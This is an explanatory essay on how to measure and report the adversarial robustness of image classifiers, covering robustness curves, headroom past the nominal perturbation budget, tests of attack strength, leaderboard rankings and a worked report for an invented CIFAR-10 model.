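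### Success rates of 2^-128 and 2^-1

No practical attack on the full AES exists, so the spare rounds its designers included add margin to a cipher that still works completely. The leading CIFAR-10 model in the RobustBench paper fails on a third of the test images at its nominal budget of 8/255, so any headroom it has beyond that budget applies only to the other two thirds.

In his 2019 talk *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini expressed this difference by comparing attack success rates, a comparison he credited to Evans.

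| Field | Attacker's success rate | Counts as broken at |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2^-128 | 2^-127 |
| System security | 2^-32 | 2^-20 |
| Machine learning | 2^-1 | 2^0 |

A rate of 2^-1 is 50%, and 2^0 is 100%. Cryptographers start to worry when an attacker's chance of success doubles, even if it remains far too small to matter. By the last row's standard, a defence whose accuracy under attack fell from 50% to 5% would not yet be broken. Carlini used the table to ask whether research on adversarial examples had reached the stage of cryptography in the 1990s. He concluded that it was closer to cryptography before Claude Shannon, who introduced the first formal notions of security in the 1940s.

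The rates in the table measure different things. The cryptographic rate is the chance that a single guess matches a 128-bit key. An attacker's overall chance grows with the number of guesses, reaching 2^-48 after 2^80 guesses. The machine-learning rate is the share of test images on which a complete search succeeds. More searching on the same image adds little, but another image gives the attacker a fresh chance. In the interview, Carlini says that about four tries will probably be enough to beat a classifier with 70% accuracy. If an attack has an independent 30% chance of succeeding on each new image, four images give it a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who has to get one particular picture past a filter can't switch to other images, and may have no chance at all.

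Carlini's version also leaves out two columns from Evans's slides, one on threat models and one on proofs. In Evans's lecture *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2019), the cryptographic attacker is limited by information theory or computing resources, while the machine-learning entry reads "artificially limited adversary". The rate of one half therefore holds only against an attacker who stays inside the perturbation ball, and the gap between the fields is wider than the exponents indicate.

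The column on proofs makes the gap look wider than it is, because it describes proofs as required in cryptography. Carlini points out in the interview that nobody has a general proof that AES is secure. Cryptographers can prove that certain known types of attack won't work, and otherwise they rely on more than twenty years of failed attempts to break it. Robust accuracy rests on the same kind of evidence, but usually much less of it.

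Standard test sets are too small to establish a failure rate as low as 2^-32, even for a nearly perfect classifier. If the best attacks failed on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, an evaluator could conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below 0.03%, or about 2^-11.7.

Finally, these rates are averages over images, and attackers can pick the weak ones. For the 20 easiest CIFAR-10 images in Evans's experiment, the white-box attack took an average of 3.6 iterations instead of 82. An attacker doesn't know in advance which images those are, but a simple greedy rule for choosing them took only 1.22 times as many iterations as the best possible choice to collect 20 adversarial examples, while picking images at random took 20 times as many. Headroom is also an average over images. A model that keeps 40% accuracy at 12/255 has some headroom, but an attacker who can choose the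 image can use one of the 60% that the model gets wrong at that budget.

### Larger perturbations and better attacks

A classifier can have headroom against larger perturbations, so that its accuracy stays acceptable when the budget grows. It can also have headroom against better attacks, so that its accuracy would stay acceptable at the same budget if someone invented a stronger method. A cipher's margin protects against better attacks. No attacker can make AES run fewer rounds, but someone might find a method that reaches an eighth round. Carlini says AES-256 is popular because attacks only get better, and even one that cut the work from 2^256 to 2^100 would leave the cipher safe.

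A robustness curve measures headroom against larger perturbations, so evaluators need to know whether this is evidence of headroom against better attacks. It is, under one condition. Suppose that future attacks can shrink the smallest known perturbation of any image at most by a factor of 1 + κ. Any image that survives today's attack at (1 + κ)ε will then survive the future attack at ε, which gives

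$$R_{\text{future}}(\varepsilon)\ \ge\ R_{\text{measured}}\big((1+\kappa)\,\varepsilon\big)$$

With κ = 10%, today's accuracy at 8.8/255 is a lower bound on the future accuracy at 8/255. If MadryLab's CIFAR-10 model loses accuracy at a constant rate as perturbations grow past its budget, that bound is 3.6 points below its present accuracy at 8/255. Better attacks lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network from the 2017 challenge by three points, so a κ of 10% would have been about right for a similar model.

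But κ is unknown, and it can be very large for a defence with gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defence they had initially selected, whatever the outcome, so their 13 breaks were not picked because they succeeded. No amount of measured headroom would have protected these defences, because accuracy under attack fell to roughly 0%, according to Carlini's talk *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning* (2021).

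A weak attack can make a defence appear to have headroom, as happened with AI-Guardian. Large headroom counts in a defence's favour only if other evidence already shows that the attack was strong.

The reverse inference also fails, because a model that has withstood years of better attacks at one budget may have no tolerance for larger changes. The MNIST network shows this even within the L∞ norm, and Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found a more extreme case in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They let an attacker freely change any pixel more than two steps from a bright part of the digit's stroke. People can still read the digits, but the network's accuracy was 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, needed no knowledge of the network and typically succeeded after six tries. At that time, nobody had refuted the claim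 that the network was robust at a budget of 0.3.

A certificate provides headroom against future attacks, since it proves that none can succeed within the certified radius. It doesn't establish any headroom against larger perturbations, even those just outside that radius.

### Weakening the defence and keeping the attack

Cryptanalysts weaken the target without changing the attacker's powers. An evaluator can do the same with a classifier by weakening the defence while keeping epsilon and the attack fixed. A defence that adds random noise could add less. A purification defence, which uses a generative model to clean each image in repeated steps before classifying it, could take fewer steps. The designer could also train a smaller network by the same method. The evaluator would then gradually restore the defence and record where the attack stops working.

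Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) devised a test based on this principle in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They build a version of the defence that is certain to be vulnerable and check whether the designers' own attack can break it.

1. Take a test image and pick random points well inside its perturbation ball, along with others on the edge of the ball.
2. Run all the points through the network up to its last layer, leaving this part of the network unchanged.
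3. Train a new last layer to tell the inner points from those on the edge. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image. If it can, every point on the edge is now an adversarial example.
4. Run the designers' attack on the altered network and see whether it finds an adversarial example.
5. Try about as many random points as the attack used queries. If random guessing succeeds too, the test was too easy.

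Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 defences published as robust under L∞. The original attacks on 11 of them failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues showed that the other two break under stronger attacks, which passed the test.

Defences that reject suspicious images need two versions of the test. The attack has to find a planted example that the detector accepts in the first version, and one that the detector rejects in the second. An attack that ignores the detector might pass the first by luck, but it should fail the second.

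Zimmermann and colleagues compare a failed test to an error in a mathematical proof. The theorem may still be true, but the proof is no reason to believe it. Their test tries the attack at a single level of difficulty and doesn't measure how far the full defence is from failing. An evaluator could test the attack at increasing levels of difficulty by planting fewer adversarial examples each time, until random guessing almost never found one, but this would still measure the attack rather than the defence.

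Varying the defence itself comes closer to measuring a safety margin, but the result is hard to interpret. Less noise doesn't always mean a weaker defence. In Cohen and colleagues' randomised smoothing results, the system with the least noise did best at small radii. A smaller network is trained separately, so it may fail for reasons unrelated to its size.

Purification steps look most like cipher rounds, but they have another problem because each additional step makes the gradient harder to compute. If an attack succeeds against five steps and fails against fifty, the longer process may have removed the adversarial examples or only hidden them from the attack. A cryptographer needn't care about this distinction, since the purpose of a cipher is to make attacks difficult. For a classifier, a better way of computing the gradient could eliminate the apparent margin all at once.

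Cryptographers have some of the same difficulties when they weaken a design in ways other than removing rounds. Fluri and colleagues warn that a scheme's parameters interact, that security can collapse at some threshold, and that an attack on a scaled-down version may use techniques that don't work on the full one. For schemes with no established way of weakening them, they asked a language model to propose easier variants. Some of these contained accidental flaws, which the models under test exploited. Each of the five models broke between 24 and 61 weakened variants, but only 6 to 12 of the full-strength schemes in the same group.

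For now, a weakened defence is most useful for checking the attack. If designers report that an attack fails against their purification defence with fifty steps, readers should want to know whether it succeeds against the same defence with one. The number of steps at which the attack stops working is also worth reporting, as long as nobody treats the steps beyond that number as a guarantee.

### Small perturbations as a reduced version of the problem

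Another way to save the analogy is to treat the perturbation ball as the reduced version. The full problem would be to classify an image correctly after any change that preserves its content. Gilmer and colleagues say this was roughly the original idea. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who helped establish the small-perturbation test, meant it as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate and hoped its solution would carry over to harder problems.

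This version of the analogy is backwards, because removing rounds from a cipher makes the attacker's task easier, while a small perturbation ball makes it harder. If nobody can break seven rounds, ten should be safe, but an attack on seven does not by itself break ten. A perturbation attack that works within 8/255 is also available to an attacker without limits, but a defence that holds within 8/255 may fail against other kinds of change. Reduced-round attacks therefore measure progress in attack, while small-perturbation results measure progress in defence.

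Success on the toy problem would still be encouraging if the solutions carried over, but Gilmer and colleagues think they have not. The best defences train directly on the measure that evaluators use to score them, and seem not to resist other kinds of attack. The repainted backgrounds tested this directly on one of the strongest defences of the time, which failed completely. That test covered one network on a very simple dataset, so it shows only that robustness to small perturbations can fail to carry over.

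### Whether attackers would stay near the budget

The best argument for measuring headroom is that the nominal budget is a convention attackers don't have to follow. In his keynote, Evans calls such limits a "very unnatural limit on adversary strength". If an attacker who fails at 8/255 can try 10/255, a model whose accuracy collapses between the two offers little protection. Of two models with the same accuracy at 8/255 and on unaltered images, the one with more headroom is the better choice. A steep drop just past the budget may also be a sign that training has fitted the model to the test. The thresholds in the MNIST network seem to be an example of such fitting.

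But this argument assumes that attackers will use slightly larger perturbations of the same kind, and Gilmer and colleagues doubt that they will use small perturbations at all. They sort attackers by what they are free to submit:

- a change to a given input that nobody could notice;
- any change to a given input that preserves its content;
- any input that looks real to a person;
- any input that carries the required content, such as an advertisement or a working virus;
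- any input whatsoever.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (July 2018) found no convincing real case in which an attacker needed the change to be unnoticeable. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film it off a television, because the viewers don't mind. A spammer who sends adverts as images makes them from scratch. Anyone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. In a similar case, Evans and his colleagues altered malicious PDF files so that they looked harmless to a malware classifier. The contents could change by any amount as long as the file still behaved like the original. A single insertion into the document's list of pages was enough for 162 of 500 files.

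Raising epsilon doesn't make the test cover such attacks. A sideways shift of one pixel is barely visible, but for most images it is a large change in any of the usual norms. A ball big enough to include the repainted MNIST backgrounds would also include pictures of other digits, so no classifier could be robust across all of it.

The simplest attack on their list, which they call the test set attack, involves no perturbation. The attacker submits ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training usually makes this easier because it raises the error rate on unaltered images. Based on the accuracies of the CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues trained, an attacker would need about 21 pictures on average to find an error in the ordinary network and about 8 in the robust one.

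Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, disagrees with the others on this point in a separate subsection. He thinks the number of errors on ordinary data matters less for security than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. Designers should weigh accuracy on ordinary inputs against accuracy under attack according to how often they expect each. The paper illustrates this with a plot for adversarial logit pairing, a defence that would beat an undefended model if at least 7.1% of inputs came from attackers. Later attacks on that defence leave little support for the figure, but this way of weighing accuracy is sound and applies to headroom too.

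If a model with more headroom loses c points on ordinary inputs and gains g points under attack, it does better overall when the share of attacked inputs exceeds

$$\frac{c}{c+g}$$

Sridhar and colleagues found that training at 12/255 instead of 8/255 raised accuracy by 8.1 points against attacks of 12/255 and lowered it by 1.1 points on unaltered images. On these numbers, the extra headroom is worthwhile if more than 12% of inputs are attacks. If the ordinary inputs are noisy or blurred, like those in CIFAR-10-C, the loss is 6.1 points and the threshold rises to 43%. Both thresholds assume that attackers use L∞ perturbations of 12/255. Against attackers who crop the video or repaint the background, the gain may be zero, and then no share of attacks would justify the loss.

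## Comparing models and writing the report

The model with the highest accuracy at 8/255 may not be the most accurate at 4/255 or 12/255. Anyone comparing models therefore needs their robustness curves and has to decide which numbers from each to publish.

### When curves cross

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposed judging models by the whole curve instead of by accuracy at one budget. Its curves plot error, so they rise with the budget. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) compared five small CIFAR-10 networks at three common L∞ budgets. The table shows their error rates converted to accuracies.

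| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training with a provable bound on the loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Wide margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide margins for several norms at once | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training comes first at 1/255 and last among the four robust methods at 8/255. The attack was PGD with a library's default settings. A stronger attack could easily change which method comes last, because the bottom two are only one point apart. The choice of attack is less likely to explain why adversarial training falls from first place to 19 points behind the leader at 8/255.

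Risse and colleagues also prove that two curves can cross any number of times. Suppose that all the data lies on a line, with class A on the left, class B on the right and a wide gap between them. One classifier puts its boundary at the left edge of the gap and the other at the right edge, so both are always correct on unaltered data. A fifth of the data lies 1 unit from the first boundary, and two fifths lie 3 units from it. The other two fifths lie 2 units from the second boundary. At a budget of 1.5, the first classifier has 80% accuracy and the second has 100%. At 2.5 the first leads by 80% to 60%, and at 3.5 the second leads by 60% to 40%. With enough such groups of data, one classifier can be more accurate at every budget on any finite list and less accurate at every budget on another. Real curves are unlikely to alternate like this, but the proof shows that comparing classifiers at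 a few budgets doesn't guarantee which is more accurate at the budgets in between.

Changing the norm can also change the shape of the robustness curve if the classifier's boundary is curved. If the boundary is flat, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve, as Göpfert and colleagues show. They placed points at exactly the same L2 distance from a parabola, so every point fails at once under L2. The same points lie at different L1 and L∞ distances, so under those norms they fail one after another, and the cliff becomes a gradual decline.

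### What papers and leaderboards publish

Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for a single budget, five for several, and five for the full range. Three of the last five studied randomised smoothing, which produces a radius for each image anyway, and one derived a theoretical bound. Only one paper measured a complete curve by attacking ordinary networks.

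The sample is small and now old, but the main leaderboard has kept the same format. On the RobustBench package page in May 2026, Croce and colleagues still use one budget for each L∞ or L2 list, with the same values for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as in their paper. CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, has an L∞ budget of 8/255. Each model's record has one field for epsilon and one for accuracy under AutoAttack. Readers can't tell from the list which models would change places at 10/255, but most of the models are free to download, so anyone with enough computing time can test them at that budget.

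### Thirty models under four norms

Scionis and colleagues did this for 20 CIFAR-10 models and ten ImageNet models, using 1,000 images for each. They measured curves under L1, L2, L∞ and L0, which counts how many values the attacker changes.

Their pool contained seven minimum-norm attacks, including DDN, FMN and a version of APGD that they adapted to look for the smallest perturbation. They ran the attacks from several random starts and also aimed them at each of the nine most likely wrong classes. They allocated a limited number of queries (forward or backward passes through the model) greedily, at each step giving more to whichever attack brought the combined curve closest to the best known curve per extra query. They stopped at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger set of attacks extends the smaller one, so an evaluator can start with the smallest set and continue later.

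Scionis and colleagues used 17 models to choose the attacks and tested them on the other 13. Over the whole curve, the 12,000-query set did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 models under L1, on 12 under L2 and on ten under L∞. At the standard L∞ budgets it did so on only five, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.2 points lower on average. Every attack in the pool uses gradients, so a model with gradient masking could still get a curve that is much too high. They acknowledge this and suggest adding black-box attacks.

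The Defense Optimality Index ranks the models without requiring a choice of epsilon. The defence frontier is the curve of a hypothetical model that is as robust on each image as the best real model is on that image. A model's index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the frontier.

Two models can have the same score but differ in accuracy at a given perturbation size. For example, on three images, one model's distances might be 4, 10 and 16, in units of 1/255, and another's 9, 12 and 9. The frontier takes the larger distance for each image, giving 9, 12 and 16, which add up to 37. Each model's distances add up to 30, so both score 30/37, or 81%. At 8/255, the first model classifies two images correctly and the second classifies all three correctly. At 12/255, the first still classifies one correctly and the second none.

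The index divides every model's area by the same number, so it ranks models exactly as their mean distances do. Adding a model to the pool can lower the existing models' scores but can't change their order. The order also hardly depended on the number of queries. In six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, it was identical at 4,000 and 12,000 queries.

The ranking depended heavily on the norm. The model that Scionis and colleagues label C6, a large network trained for L∞ with generated images, ranked first of 20 under L∞ but 16th under L2. A model trained for L1 ranked first under L1 but 16th under L∞. A model's index for one norm is therefore a poor guide to its index for another.

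### How often the ranking changes

Scionis and colleagues also ranked the models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at ten budgets. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. Under L∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two.

The paper's introduction presents these changes in rank as occurring beyond the standard budget, but the counts cover the whole tested range, including smaller budgets. At very small budgets, the order mostly follows accuracy on unaltered images, so some reshuffling is inevitable. Many models also have similar accuracies. At an L2 budget of 0.5, only four points separate eighth place from 13th, and with 1,000 images the margin of error on each accuracy is about three points, so some models may have moved several places largely by chance.

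Scionis and colleagues show two pairs of models whose ranking reverses only past the standard budget, one under L2 and one under L∞. They call the L∞ pair, on ImageNet, the only such case they observed. At 4/255, one model in that pair leads by 54.1% to 45.3%, but the areas are almost equal because the other model leads at larger budgets.

Their own results imply more L∞ crossings than that. The next table adds accuracies on unaltered images from Croce and colleagues.

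| Model | No attack | L∞ 8/255 | Defense Optimality Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 92.16% | 67.9% | 83.8% |
| C19 | 92.44% | 67.8% | 83.7% |
| C6 | 88.74% | 66.7% | 87.7% |

C6 has the largest area, even though it is less accurate than the other two models both with no attack and at 8/255. If C6's mean distance is about 12/255, as estimated earlier, its lead in area is roughly 0.5/255. To gain that much before 8/255, it would need to be almost seven points ahead on average over a range where it trails at both ends, so it almost certainly overtakes them past 8/255. RobustBench lists the same order at 8/255 on all 10,000 test images, so the order isn't an accident of the sample. On ImageNet, the model with the highest accuracy at 4/255 is fourth by area, which suggests that accuracy curves cross there too.

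So even among models trained for L∞, the best model at 8/255 can be the wrong choice for someone who needs robustness at 12/255. We can't work out from the areas how far past 8/255 the order changes.

### Rejecting a weaker model early

A new model doesn't always need the full evaluation. Suppose an evaluator has already attacked an established model with 12,000 queries per image. Scionis and colleagues suggest attacking the new model with 4,000 queries on the same images and comparing the curves. More queries can't raise the new model's curve, so if it already lies below the established model's curve at every budget, the evaluator can reject the new model and skip the remaining 8,000 queries per image. If the curves cross or come close, the evaluator continues to 8,000 or 12,000 queries.

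They give an example in which C6 is the established model, and write that no additional query could reverse the outcome. This holds only if no better attack lowers the established model's curve, which is also an upper bound, below the new model's. If the established model has gradient masking, an evaluator following the rule could reject a model that is more robust. An evaluator should therefore also attack a model with black-box and adaptive methods before using it as the standard for rejecting others.

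### What each summary hides

The area under an accuracy curve gives equal weight to a point of accuracy at 2/255 and at 20/255. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) gives an example from certified models, where the average radius is the area under the certified curve. Changes to the training method raised the average from 0.486 to 0.554, while accuracy fell from 81.3% to 75.0% at radius 0 and rose from 32.4% to 48.1% at radius 0.75. A designer who needs the larger radius might accept this tradeoff, but couldn't detect it from the average alone.

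Part of the area may also come from budgets at which the original label is no longer right. The remedy is to stop counting at the largest budget where labels hold, written ε_v:

$$A(\varepsilon_v)=\int_0^{\varepsilon_v}R(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(d_i,\varepsilon_v)$$

An image with a distance of 30/255 then adds no more than one with a distance of ε_v.

The right limit depends on the dataset. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest L∞ distance between images of different classes and found 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. Robustness and accuracy must conflict starting at half this distance, not at the full distance as they assume. Half of 0.07 is about 9/255, so a budget of 8/255 is close to the limit for traffic signs but far below the limit for CIFAR-10. (Their CIFAR-10 distance is larger than the 0.212 mentioned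 earlier because they searched only 10,000 images.) Calculating these limits does not replace asking people to label attacked images.

*Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (2024) proposes another single number, adversarial hypervolume, that combines the size of the perturbation with the loss of confidence it causes. This number can reflect a drop in a model's confidence before the model makes an error. But rescaling a network's scores changes its confidence without changing its answers, so two equally robust models could presumably get different values.

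The median distance isn't skewed by a few extremely robust images, but it also doesn't show how easily the least robust images fail. Two models with the same median of 9/255 could fail on 10% and 45% of images, respectively, at 8/255. Beyond the median, a model's accuracy could drop immediately or hold until 20/255.

Accuracy at several budgets is the easiest summary to check and to compare across papers. But it can miss a narrow drop between two budgets, and designers can choose the budgets that favour their model.

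Headroom is the most practical of these summaries, but it depends heavily on the choice of floor. Where the curve is nearly flat, lowering the floor by two points can add a lot of headroom. A model that is below the floor at its nominal budget has no headroom. At a floor of 50%, headroom is the median distance minus the nominal budget.

The most useful results to report are accuracy at the nominal budget, the accuracy curve, and headroom at accuracy floors that the evaluator fixed beforehand, all limited to perturbation sizes at which the labels are still valid. Area under the curve is better for sorting a large collection of models than for choosing between two.

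### A model report for an invented classifier

Heron is an invented CIFAR-10 classifier whose designers claim robustness at 8/255. They fixed the floors and the rules below before running any attacks.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Robust to L∞ changes of up to 8/255, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 |
| Training budget | 8/255 |
| Attacker | Knows the weights and the defence, wants any wrong answer, has no limit on computing |
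| Outside the claim | Other norms, cropping, rotation, new images |
| Test set | All 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images |
| Slope just below 8/255 | 4.5 points per 1/255 (from 6/255 to 8/255) |
| Slope just above 8/255 | 5.2 points per 1/255 (from 8/255 to 10/255) |
| Steepest 1/255 above 8/255 | 5.4 points (from 8.3/255 to 9.3/255) |
| Headroom at a 50% floor | 1.0/255 |
| Headroom at a 40% floor | 3.0/255, of which 2.0/255 with valid labels |
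| Largest tested budget with valid labels | 10/255 |
| Mean distance | 9.9/255, or 6.8/255 when counting stops at 10/255 |
| Accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5 | 60.3% |

The designers drew the curve from the smallest distance that any attack found for each image. At some budgets they also showed people 400 attacked images and asked which class they saw. They count the original labels as valid as long as people's agreement with them stays within five points of the rate for unaltered images.

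| L∞ budget | Accuracy | People who chose the original label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 98% |
| 2/255 | 81.6% | – |
| 4/255 | 73.2% | – |
| 6/255 | 64.4% | – |
| 8/255 | 55.4% | 96% |
| 10/255 | 45.0% | 95% |
| 12/255 | 35.4% | 90% |
| 16/255 | 19.5% | 78% |
| 24/255 | 4.1% | – |
| 32/255 | 0.6% | – |
| 41/255 | 0% | – |

A good result under a short attack does not replace an attack-strength sweep. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) compares 42 image encoders, networks that turn pictures into lists of numbers, under PGD with 10 and 200 steps. The share of images that survived the short attack did not predict how much more accuracy the long one would remove (rank correlation −0.006). A measure based on how far the short attack reduced the margin predicted this much better (rank correlation 0.811). Heron's designers ran an attack-strength sweep at two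 budgets.

| Attack | 8/255 | 10/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps, one start | 58.9% | 50.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, ten starts | 57.3% | 47.9% |
| Square Attack alone (black-box) | 62.0% | 53.1% |
| AutoAttack | 55.6% | 45.6% |
| All attacks, combined image by image | 55.4% | 45.3% |
| The same with twice the steps and restarts | 55.4% | 45.0% |

The last doubling broke three more images at 8/255 and 34 more at 10/255. The designers had set a tolerance of ten.

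### How a reviewer would read it

A reviewer would start with the attacks, since every other entry depends on them. Accuracy falls to zero at 41/255, well below the budget at which an attacker could turn every picture grey. The black-box attack is weaker than the white-box ones, so there is no obvious sign of gradient masking. PGD alone would have overstated accuracy by about two points at 8/255 and three at 10/255.

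The attack has converged at 8/255 by the designers' rule, so the reviewer can accept 55.4%, with a margin of error of one point for the choice of images. It has not converged at 10/255, which is worth a request for a longer run but doesn't undermine the result. If stronger attacks removed another full point there, the headroom at the 50% floor would shrink by only about 0.1/255.

Heron loses 9.0 points between 6/255 and 8/255 and 10.4 points between 8/255 and 10/255. The standard error of the difference is about 0.4 points, so the curve does get steeper, but only slightly. Heron's slope grows by a factor of 1.2, compared with about 36 for the MNIST network by Mądry and his colleagues. Heron's curve also has no narrow cliff, which its steepest stretch would have shown.

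The reviewer should credit Heron with headroom of 2.0/255 at the 40% floor instead of 3.0/255, because the full headroom ends at 11/255 and the designers have shown that the labels hold only up to 10/255. Even that limit may be too high, since the people in the test saw perturbations designed to fool Heron, and an attacker who set out to change what people see might succeed with a smaller perturbation. Almost a third of Heron's area also lies past 10/255, so the reviewer should use the smaller mean distance of 6.8/255.

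Suppose a rival model, Egret, has 57.0% accuracy at 8/255 and 42.0% at 10/255 on the same images. A leaderboard based on accuracy at 8/255 would put Egret first. Linear interpolation suggests that Heron overtakes Egret at about 8.7/255, and Heron leads by three points at 10/255, where the labels are still valid. If something in the system limits changes to 8/255, Egret is the better choice. If 8/255 is only the number that researchers usually test, the reviewer should prefer Heron, provided that it still leads at 10/255 when both models face the longer attack.
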